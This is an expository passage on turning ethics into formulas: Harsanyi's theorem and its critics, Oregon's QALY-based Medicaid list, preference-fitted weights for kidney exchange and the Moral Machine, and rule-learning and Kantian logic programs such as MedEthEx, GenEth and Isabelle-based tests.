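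Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but argued for maximin. Suppose one society gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.4. Harsanyi's observer picks the first because its average is 0.5 rather than 0.4. Maximin ranks the second higher because its worst-off person has 0.4 rather than 0.1. Many people would agree with Rawls here. But maximin also ranks (0.11, 0.11) above (0.9, 0.1), where one person loses 0.79 so that the other can gain 0.01.

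### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article, the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring the moral ranking to satisfy independence. Suppose Alice and Ben have equal claims to one dose of a medicine. Giving it to Alice produces a utility of 1 for her and 0 for Ben, and giving it to Ben produces the reverse. If a coin toss decides, each has an expected utility of 0.5. The total is 1 in all three cases, so the sum ranks the coin toss no higher than giving the dose to Alice. Many people think the toss is fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

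Independence implies the result that Diamond rejects. If giving the dose to Alice and giving it to Ben are equally good, replacing one with the other in half of a lottery can't change the lottery's value. So a coin toss between Alice and Ben is as good as a toss between Alice and Alice, which is the same as giving Alice the dose.

Defenders of independence can object that if a machine ranks tossing a coin above giving the dose to either person, and reapplies that ranking after each toss, it will never hand over the medicine. If the coin comes up for Alice, the options are the same as before, so tossing ranks highest again. Harsanyi asked in the title of a 1975 article whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Defenders can add that tosses stop officials from favouring their friends, and that a sum can count this benefit.

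A different reply keeps both the axiom and the intuition by describing the outcomes more fully, so that being passed over is distinct from losing a fair toss. If being passed over is 0.2 worse for Ben, giving the dose directly to Alice totals 0.8 and the toss totals 1. This also ends the loop, because after one toss Alice has won fairly, and a second toss would take that win away from her.

Even if outcomes are redescribed to include fairness, Pareto indifference lets fairness affect the moral ranking only if it makes someone better or worse off. A person who thinks unfairness is bad even when it harms nobody has to reject Pareto indifference instead of independence. Redescription also leaves independence unable to rule anything out if a designer may split an outcome in two whenever the axiom gives an unwelcome answer. The designer would need to decide in advance which differences between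 outcomes count, and the world state would have to record how people came to have things as well as who has them.

Critics can also change the account of individual good. If an even chance of the medicine is worth 0.6 to each person rather than 0.5, the toss totals 1.2, which is more than the 1 from giving the dose directly. But each person's good then no longer follows expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply.

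### Whether these utilities measure well-being

Sen accepted Harsanyi's proof but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. Lottery utilities represent choices under risk, and Sen argued that they need not measure how well someone's life is going. Suppose well-being has its own scale and everyone is cautious, so that each person's lottery utility is the square root of their well-being.

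| State | Well-being | Total well-being | Lottery utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Q | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

Someone who adds well-being ranks P higher, and someone who adds lottery utilities ranks Q higher. The theorem supports only the second ranking.

John Weymark developed a related objection in 1991, which Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) distinguish from Sen's in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. The axioms concern only how lotteries are ranked, so representing those rankings by expected utility is a convenience. Squaring everyone's utilities would leave each person's ranking and the moral ranking unchanged, but the formula for the moral ranking would now add the square roots of the new utilities instead of the utilities themselves. Weymark concluded that the sum has no moral significance of its own.

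Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the premises must choose policies by a sum of lottery utilities. He said that doing so while refusing to call the utilities a measure of welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". He also thought that a person's choices under risk reveal how much each gain matters to them. In the table's example, going from 0 to 36 units of well-being raises utility by 6, while going from 36 to 100 raises it by only 4. On Harsanyi's reading, the first 36 units matter more than the next 64. Critics reply that these utilities may instead reflect the person's dislike of risk.

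Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was entitled to his conclusion. She compares "well-being" to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. The phrase "how much better" may have been just as ambiguous when early utilitarians used it. In that case, Harsanyi gave the phrase a precise meaning and proved something about it. She grants that he established only weighted utilitarianism, because how to compare one person's well-being with another's remains an open question.

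Fleurbaey and Mongin start from the critics' assumption that an independent scale of well-being exists and that a classical utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's well-being on that scale. They also assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical conditions, including enough variety in people's well-being, they prove that the independent scale must match the lottery scale except for its zero and unit.

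The table shows why. Suppose the utilitarian must choose between a coin toss that gives one person 100 and the other 0, and a guaranteed 36 for each. Both people prefer the guarantee, since it gives each a utility of 6 and the toss gives each an expected 5. But the toss produces more total well-being, 100 compared with 72. The utilitarian must then overrule both people or give up the separate scale. Sen's defenders can still overrule them, on the ground that people's caution shouldn't reduce the total good. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considered a different defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He granted that Broome and Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but did not accept that their defence answers the objection.

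If the premises hold, a weighted sum of lottery utilities gives the right ranking whether or not anyone calls those utilities well-being. The theorem does not justify adding up survey answers in which people rate their happiness from 0 to 10. To use those answers, someone building a moral equation would first have to show that a person would take the same risk to move from 2 to 4 as to move from 6 to 8.

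## Formulas fitted to public preferences

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, so anyone who uses a weighted sum has to get them from somewhere else. In 1990 the US state of Oregon tried to get them from the public. In 1987 it had stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and it then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. After the outcry, legislators wanted a defensible way to decide what to cover.

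They planned to insure everyone below the federal poverty line and to pay for fewer treatments. An independent commission would rank every treatment, and the state would pay for them from the top of the list down until the money ran out.

### Oregon's formula

The commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, such as appendicitis with appendectomy, because a treatment's effectiveness depends on what it is treating. Its first list used this formula:

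cost per QALY = cost of treatment / [(quality with treatment − quality without) × years the benefit lasts]

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number for its quality. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0, so two years at a quality of 0.5 are worth one healthy year.

The quality numbers came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, described in the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991). Respondents rated symptoms and limitations from 0 (death) to 100 (perfect health). They placed needing glasses close to perfect health, and burns, depression and problems with drugs or alcohol among the worst symptoms. Surveys of this kind usually can't ask about every complete state of health because there are too many. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid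 Proposal* (1992), just five attributes with three levels each make 243 combinations.

Doctors estimated the probability of each outcome after five years, with and without treatment, because few studies had measured these probabilities. *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* (Baker, 1999), a set of lecture notes, reports that a year of chronic pain, stiffness, weakness or numbness counted as 0.747 of a year in full health. Suppose a $1,200 treatment restores 90% of patients to full health and leaves 10% in chronic pain, while without treatment half die and half live in chronic pain.

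- Quality with treatment: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.747 = 0.975
- Quality without treatment: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.747 = 0.374

The gain is about 0.6. If it lasts 20 years, the treatment yields 12 QALYs at about $100 each.

Baker puts the number of pairs on the first list at about 1,600. The results struck almost everyone as wrong. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, recall that correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The most famous example set capping a tooth with exposed pulp beside surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman. The physician David Hadorn gave the inputs in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

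| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality | Years | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Ectopic pregnancy surgery | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 34.1 | $118 |

Appendectomy came out at $122 per QALY, in the same part of the list.

### Why the list failed

Hadorn blamed the method itself. He thought people feel a duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, whatever the cost. Ethicists call this the rule of rescue. The formula has no term for this duty, so on Hadorn's view better data would still have produced a list that the public rejected. Coby Howard's case supports him, because the public objected to one boy being denied treatment without comparing what else the money could buy.

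The physician David Eddy defended the method in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-effectiveness Analysis Fail?* (1991). He argued that the operation costs as much as capping 105 teeth, so critics shouldn't have compared it with capping just one. By the table's figures, 105 caps yield 33.6 QALYs, almost as many as the operation. He also argued that people who already know what is important don't need the analysis, so a list that surprises them isn't necessarily wrong.

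Eddy did find errors in the data. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to the editor, says he blamed faulty costs, imprecise definitions of the health states, and a method misapplied to egalitarian goals. It also says he thought the formula left out important values, including the rule of rescue, so he and Hadorn agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. They disagreed mainly about whether a better formula could include those values.

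Errors in the quality numbers could easily have produced the tooth-cap result. A gain of 0.08 implies that sparing 12 or 13 people a bad tooth for a year is worth a year of healthy life. If the true gain were 0.01, a cap would cost about $950 per QALY and would fall far lower on the list. Ratings near the top of the scale seem especially unreliable. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) describes a survey about a harmless cyst on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month. The average rating was 92 out of 100, which taken literally makes the cyst about a twelfth as bad as death.

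Correcting the number would not answer Hadorn's point, though. At a gain of 0.01, the operation is worth about 850 capped teeth instead of 105, but someone may still refuse to let a woman die for any number of teeth.

Eddy suggested that the formula could include the satisfaction people get from knowing that others will receive the care they need. He called this "vicarious utility" and wanted surveys to measure it. Surveys could ask, for example, how many cures are worth one saved life. Someone may rate a condition as halfway between death and health, yet prefer saving 25 lives to curing 100 people of it. The rating implies that a cure is worth half a life, but the choice implies that it is worth less than a quarter. Baker doubts that this would help much, because the new questions seem even harder to answer than the old ones.

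Baron and Ubel tested another explanation. Seventy people rated 16 treatments online with the costs shown, then saw a ranking built from their own ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change it, and they tended to move expensive and highly beneficial treatments up. Baron and Ubel think people weigh cost when they give a number but look mostly at benefit when they read a list. The effect was small, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and the direction people moved it. The study still shows that people can reject a ranking that follows from their own answers, so a formula fitted to ratings may fail even when the ratings are sincere and the arithmetic is right.

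### The revised list and the federal objection

The commission dropped the cost ratio and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Each of its 11 members weighted three attributes from 0 to 100: value to society, value to the individual who needs the service, and whether the service is essential to basic care. They then scored every category from 1 to 10 on each attribute. The commission's report gives the example of a member who scores infertility services 10 for value to the individual, 2 for value to society and 1 for being essential. If that member's weights for those attributes were 40, 80 and 100, respectively, the total would be 400 + 160 + 100 = 660, out of a possible 2,200.

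The category ranked first by the average of the members' totals was treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery. Fillings for tooth decay were in the tenth category and infertility services in the fifteenth. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by their gain in quality, without considering cost. Members then moved items by hand if their positions seemed unreasonable, and cost was one of the things they considered. The final list had 709 entries.

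This is close to the strict ordering of principles that Badger's students tried. It accounts for the duty to rescue without assigning it a numerical value, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. The commission counted a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients would die, so a small change in an estimated death rate could move a treatment past hundreds of others.

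Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services refused. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024), a submission to Oregon's legislature, reproduces the decision. The department said the list conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act because it rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's. People without a disability tend to underrate the lives of people who have one, and the commission's own report had noted that respondents who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did.

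Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect. But its own analysis showed that setting every survey value to 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places in the ranking, and one of them 161 places.

The disability objection exposes a problem with QALYs that better surveys can't fully solve. Suppose an operation would give each of two patients 20 more years, one in full health and one in a wheelchair with a quality score of 0.75. Saving the first yields 20 QALYs and saving the second yields 15. We could close the gap by raising that score to 1, but then a treatment that let the second patient walk again would produce no gain and rank last. Robert Kaplan, who developed the scale behind Oregon's survey, made a similar complaint after the state removed the quality adjustment to satisfy the department. He said the new method undervalued treatments that improve a disabled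 person's condition without curing it.

The federal government approved a revised plan in 1993. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, say that the commissioners' judgment played a larger part once the survey was gone. In 2006 the commission adopted a new formula:

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for services

The impact is a sum of ratings for things like lost years of healthy life, suffering and effects on other people. The commission itself chose the category weights, which run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. These weights can easily outweigh everything else. Treatment for a condition that clears up by itself has a weight of 5, so it scores at most 625, even with an impact of 25 and the top effectiveness of 5. A maternity treatment with an impact of 2 and an effectiveness of 4 scores 800 if patients always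 need it.

Oregon is still the only state with such a list, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*, and the funding line has not moved since 2012. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) confirmed to legislators that federal officials have given the state until 1 January 2027 to stop using the ranking to decide coverage.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Oregon's survey asked people to rate conditions one at a time. Researchers can instead ask people to choose between two patients, then infer the weights from their choices. They have tried this with kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If a husband can't give a kidney to his wife and a sister can't give one to her brother, the husband may be able to give to the brother and the sister to the wife. Algorithms search large pools for the set of swaps that produces the most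 transplants, and often several sets tie.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public preferences to break the ties. They first asked people which features of patients should matter, then built eight patient profiles by combining two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of general health. A new group of 289 people chose between profiles. The researchers gave each profile a weight w that best fitted the choices under this rule:

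probability that people choose A over B = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

Suppose 80% of people choose profile A over B and 75% choose B over C. A's weight is then four times B's, and B's is three times C's, so A's is twelve times C's. The rule predicts that about 92% would choose A over C, and the researchers can check such predictions against people's answers. When two sets of swaps produce equally many transplants, the algorithm picks the set whose patients have the larger total weight. The weights therefore never reduce the number of transplants, though in simulations the favoured profiles got kidneys more often.

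These weights measure how consistently people prefer one patient over another, not how much better they think that choice is. If everyone would give the kidney to whichever patient is likely to live a month longer, the best fit to their answers makes that patient's weight as large as possible. A question on which people feel strongly but are almost evenly split would produce nearly equal weights. Using the weights only to break ties limits this problem, but the totals still trade some patients off against others.

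*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a larger, similar project. Its researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should and should not count, organize the answers into a list, and check the list with new participants. They then construct cases in which the features conflict, and train a model to predict each person's choices. Participants may also flip a coin instead of choosing, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter. The researchers don't ask people directly how much each feature matters, though this would be simpler, because people seem worse at reporting these weights than at naming the relevant features.

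Early surveys found wide agreement that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. People were divided over criminal records, mental health and dependants. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that each feature can have one fixed weight. For example, having five children may count in a patient's favour, but much less if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A model can include such interactions, but the number of possible conflicts grows exponentially with the number of features, so researchers cannot ask people about all of them.

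### When people change their answers

All these methods treat a person's answer as evidence of a settled preference. Kyle Boerstler, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked the same participants the same questions about who should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order. In controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. They changed more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

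A survey that asks each question once can't distinguish disagreement between people from wavering by each person. Suppose 85 of 100 people choose patient A. Those 85 may firmly favour A while the other 15 firmly favour B, or all 100 may lean towards A but sometimes choose B. The fitted weights are the same in both cases, but only the first group contains a minority with a real objection.

Random errors in people's answers mostly average out in a large sample. They are a bigger problem for a model of one person, such as the one Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to train on a transplant surgeon's own judgments. Repeating the questions would help, since the model could then flag cases on which the surgeon has no stable view. But if her answers shift because she is changing her mind, averaging them would mix her old view with her current one.

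### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of this kind was the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. It showed visitors a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, such as hitting three elderly pedestrians or swerving and killing two young passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. These factors were combined at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately.

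The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. On average, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than elderly ones. Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that included Japan and China. It was stronger in a Southern cluster that included many Latin American countries, where the preference for humans over pets was weaker. Visitors chose to take part, and those who gave their details were mostly young men with a college education, so the results don't represent the views of whole countries.

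In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a decision procedure using about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people from the data.

1. Describe each outcome by 22 features, such as how many people of each type it affects and whether they are passengers.
2. For each voter, find the weight on each feature that best predicts that voter's choices.
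3. Average the weights across all voters.
4. In a new dilemma, score each outcome with the average weights and choose the highest.

The procedure can judge dilemmas that nobody has voted on. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the researchers don't allow for every possible combination of rankings. They model the voters as a group whose choices vary around shared average scores, and they prove that under this model many voting rules would pick the same winner. This result depends on their assumption about how people's preferences vary, and the procedure still makes interpersonal comparisons. If two voters have the same priorities but one answers more consistently, the fitting procedure gives that voter larger weights, and therefore more influence on the average unless a designer rescales the weights.

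Averaging also favours majorities. Suppose 60% of voters care only about one feature and 40% care only about another. The average weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so when the two groups disagree, the minority gets its way only if the outcomes differ more than 1.5 times as much on its feature as on the majority's. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Michael Feffer and colleagues (2023) found that, in a population with two such groups, the minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes even when everyone answers honestly. If voters exaggerate to get their way and the answers settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

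The questions may also have created some of the preferences. The website made visitors choose who would die, so they had no way to say that age or status should be irrelevant. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added the option of treating people equally, and most participants chose it for features such as sex, age and status. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age may still pick the younger person if forced to choose. If a programmer turns that choice into a weight, the car will discriminate by age even though the respondent didn't want it to.

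### Correcting preferences before using them

A sincere, stable and widely shared preference can still be a prejudice. Visitors to the Moral Machine website, for example, tended to spare people of higher social status, and a formula that accurately reproduced this tendency would be worse than one that did not. The same objection applies to any system fitted to people's answers, including Delphi, a later program trained on crowd workers' judgments of everyday actions.

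Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that designers should predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea partly from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can give some participants more information than others and measure how their judgments change. They can hide patients' race and religion, along with details such as postcodes that would reveal them indirectly. They can also check whether otherwise similar black and white patients are equally likely to get a kidney, and correct the model if they are not.

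The standards are meant to be the participants' own. This works well for race, since most people in the surveys agree that it should not affect who gets a kidney. It works less well for biases that the majority endorses, and most participants said that drinking should count against a patient. Oregon's list had ranked liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690 and for other cirrhosis at line 366. Federal officials objected because they saw no medical reason for the difference and regarded alcoholism as a disability. A filter based on participants' standards would keep a preference that the officials wanted removed, so somebody has to decide which standard prevails.

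More information won't always settle what an ideal judge would think. Non-disabled people may rate life in a wheelchair too low because they don't know what it is like. Wheelchair users do know, but some of their higher ratings may come from lowered expectations. Someone who understood both points could still be unsure which rating to use, and the choice would change the QALYs.

Idealised predictions are also hard to test. A programmer can check an ordinary model against answers held back from its training, but nobody can supply the answers of a person free from ignorance and bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to use the predictions only as advice. They describe a surgeon who gets a call at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient will receive a kidney. If the model's prediction differs from her choice, she has a reason to think again or call a colleague, but she still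 makes the decision.

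## Programs that weigh duties and test rules

A program can also learn from ethicists instead of the public, and judge actions by duties as well as outcomes. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started with a program called Jeremy, based on Bentham's utilitarianism. It took a user's estimates of how pleasant each action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, multiplied them by rough likelihoods, and added the results. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that they looked for another method because this arithmetic can approve killing one person to save five.

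The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and the Andersons thought this would let people rationalise whatever they wanted to do. They built a program, MedEthEx, to provide a procedure for making that decision in one kind of medical conflict.

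### Learning a rule from four cases

A competent adult refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx describes each option by three integers:

- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm: from −2 (allows severe harm) to 2 (prevents severe harm)
- beneficence, or improving the patient's life: from −2 to 2
- respect for autonomy: −1 for trying again, 1 for accepting a decision that is not fully autonomous, and 2 for accepting one that is

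A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and from things like pain or irrational fear. The researchers trained the program on four cases, taking the right answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The table lists the integers in the order above.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
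|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a facial growth, because depression has resigned him to being an outcast | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

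The program works with the differences between the two options. In the antibiotic case, accepting minus trying again gives −4, −4 and 3. Reversing the subtraction gives 4, 4 and −3, which serves as an example of a wrong answer. Inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to fit labelled examples, then finds a rule that covers every right answer and no wrong one. MedEthEx learned that one option is preferable to another if its differences meet any of these conditions:

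- autonomy is at least 3
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic meets the first condition. Trying again meets none of the four, because its autonomy difference of −3 is too low. The conditions mean that the health worker should try again only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or forgo a large benefit.

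The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of integers, and the rule learned from four of them gives an answer for all 18. But somebody has to judge the patient's autonomy before the program runs. If the health worker decides that the religious patient's upbringing left him too afraid to choose freely, and enters 1 instead of 2, the differences for trying again become 4, 4 and −2. These meet the third condition, so the verdict reverses.

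Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, say they use logical rules partly because fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. No weighted sum with positive weights gives the right answer in all four cases. The right answer about the antibiotic requires autonomy to weigh more than 4/3 of the other two duties combined, while the right answer about the chemotherapy requires it to weigh less than the other two combined.

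But this result depends on the integers, which only rank the degrees. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 9 instead of 2, weights of 1.5 for nonmaleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would match the learned rule in all 18 cases. A moral equation can therefore reproduce the rule if someone chooses the scale to fit.

### How GenEth compared with ethicists

An ethicist using GenEth describes a case, names the features that matter, says how strongly each is present and picks the better action. The program infers duties to increase or reduce those features, so it doesn't need a list of duties in advance. It then learns a rule as MedEthEx did.

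One set of cases concerned when a car should take control from its driver. It should take over if the driver keeps drifting out of the lane or is speeding badly for no reason, but not if the driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger. From six such cases, GenEth learned a rule with five alternative conditions for preferring one action to another. Two of these are that the action better prevents a collision and that it better keeps the car in its lane.

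These two conditions can contradict each other. For example, a driver may be staying in lane but heading for a bale of hay when the car could swerve into an empty lane. Taking control is better for preventing a collision, and leaving the driver alone is better for keeping the car in its lane, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cover few of the possible interactions, and more cases would refine the rule.

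In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the program. The questions about refused treatment caused the most disagreement.

One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, and on those the test measures whether outside ethicists accept the labels, not whether the rule extends to new situations. The sample is also small, and people had chosen in advance which features the program would consider.

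### Whether a feature always counts the same way

Moral particularists doubt that any rule of this kind could be adequate. Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count for nothing, or count against it, in another. Borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Pleasure usually makes an action better, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes torture worse. John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows, because however carefully someone writes the rules, applying them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases.

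This is a strong objection to giving each feature one fixed weight, but a learned rule can represent interactions between features. In MedEthEx, a large benefit is a reason to try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. In GenEth's driving rule, speeding justifies taking control only if taking control doesn't put somebody at greater risk.

The program can also detect when its features are too few. In *GENETH*, an earlier account of the program, Anderson and Anderson describe teaching it when a medication-reminder system should notify an overseer about a patient. If the patient declines a medicine after a reminder, the ethicist says not to notify the overseer when the medicine offers a small benefit, but to do so when it would make debilitating symptoms vanish. Both cases initially had the same integers, so the program reported a contradiction, and the ethicist widened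 the scale for benefit. A later case, in which the patient did not respond at all, produced another contradiction, which the ethicist resolved by adding interaction with the patient as a feature.

An ethicist could handle the example of the stolen book by adding a feature for who owns it. The example of the torturer is harder for these programs because their conditions set only minimum values, so satisfying a duty more fully can never make an action less preferable. They can represent a feature that stops mattering, but not one that counts for an action in one case and against it in another. The ethicist would have to replace "pleasure" with "innocent pleasure" and "cruel pleasure", and would then be making the moral judgment while describing the case. A rule with upper as well as lower limits could represent the reversal directly, as could a neural network like Delphi.

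McDowell's objection is harder to answer because it concerns exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. The program reports a contradiction only after an ethicist labels a case that conflicts with an earlier one, and until then it applies the old rule to the exception. Particularists haven't shown that rules must fail often, and a rule for one hospital dilemma may need few exceptions. But ten features with three degrees each give 59,049 combinations, so ethicists could check only a small share.

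### Testing actions against Kant's principles

Some programs test an action without scoring it. Under Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, you should act only on principles that you could will everyone to act on. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) wrote this formula in a logic of obligation and added it to Isabelle, a program that finds and checks mathematical proofs.

Singh's program judges maxims. A maxim has the form "in circumstances C, do act A to achieve goal G", and the test works as follows:

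1. Suppose that everyone acts on the maxim.
2. Ask whether acting on it would still be an effective way for the agent to achieve G.
3. If not, the maxim is prohibited.

If everyone acted on the maxim "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan to get easy money", lenders would stop lending and the promise would no longer bring in money. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in asking whether the maxim would defeat its own goal, not whether the act would become impossible. The difference matters for acts like killing, which remain possible however many people do them.

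Isabelle has no built-in facts about lenders or lies, so Singh has to supply them. To prove that lying is prohibited, the program needs a definition of a lie as a deliberate falsehood told for a goal that requires somebody to believe it, and the assumption that if everyone told a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. With the same assumption, the program finds joking permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

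The program also needs a maxim as input, and a dishonest user can choose one that passes. For example, a user called John Doe could submit a maxim that allows lying for quick cash only to people with that name. The maxim passes because few people are called John Doe, and their lies would not destroy trust. The program cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant, so it cannot reject the maxim for including an irrelevant detail such as a name. Singh treats this as an open problem. Before anyone can use the program in practice, somebody has to find a way to turn a real situation into the right maxim.

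Kant also said never to treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned this into a test on a causal model. The user lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, the goals of each action, and whom each event affects for better or worse. The program then applies these definitions:

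- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none of its goals harms them.
- An action treats a person as a means if it affects them through something that helps to cause one of its goals. A stricter version covers anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action.
- An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

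Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing her happy will make Celia happy. If Celia's happiness is his only goal, he has used Alice merely as a means, and the action is forbidden even though everyone benefits. If he also wants Alice to be happy, it is permitted. The events and effects are the same in both cases, so a score based only on who ends up happy could not distinguish them. Whoever builds the model has to know what Bob wants, and that requires a usable account of intention.

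The two definitions of a means also give different results for the runaway trolley. Diverting it kills one person, but his death doesn't help save the other five. The first definition therefore permits pulling the lever, but the stricter one forbids it. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of definition to the user.

Neither definition requires Bob to rescue Alice if she is drowning, since he isn't using her by walking past. For such cases, Lindner and Bentzen add a principle that ranks the permitted actions by how many people their goals benefit and requires one of the highest-ranked. They still found no satisfactory way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

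### Turning duties into a ranking

Some philosophers argue that the test itself can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, which is called consequentializing a theory. James Dreier defended the idea in 1993, and Douglas Portmore developed it from 2007 onwards. The ranking takes in whatever the theory says makes actions right or wrong, so an outcome includes who did what and why, as well as how people fared. If a theory forbids lying, outcomes in which the agent lies rank below the alternatives. The instruction "bring about the highest-ranked outcome" then gives the same verdicts as the original theory.

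As with Transplant, the ranking may have to depend on who is acting. Suppose Ann can stop Bob and Carl from killing one person each only by killing one person herself. Let P be the state in which Ann kills one person, and Q the state in which Bob and Carl kill one person each. If Ann has a duty not to kill, she must refrain, so her ranking must put Q above P.

Now suppose Bob is deciding. Carl will do whatever Bob does, and Ann will kill her victim if the two men hold back. Bob is choosing between the same two states, but the duty tells him to refrain, so his ranking must put P above Q. No shared ranking can do both. A formula can, if it includes the agent as an input:

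score for an agent = −(number of deaths) − 10 × (number of people that agent kills)

| State | Ann's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| P: Ann kills one person | −11 | −1 |
| Q: Bob and Carl kill one person each | −2 | −12 |

The designer chooses the 10, and that value would let Ann kill one person to prevent twelve killings. To ban killing absolutely, the formula would have to give her duty not to kill strict priority over preventing other killings. If killing someone today would keep Ann from killing two people later, the formula would also have to include the time of the choice and give extra weight to what she does now.

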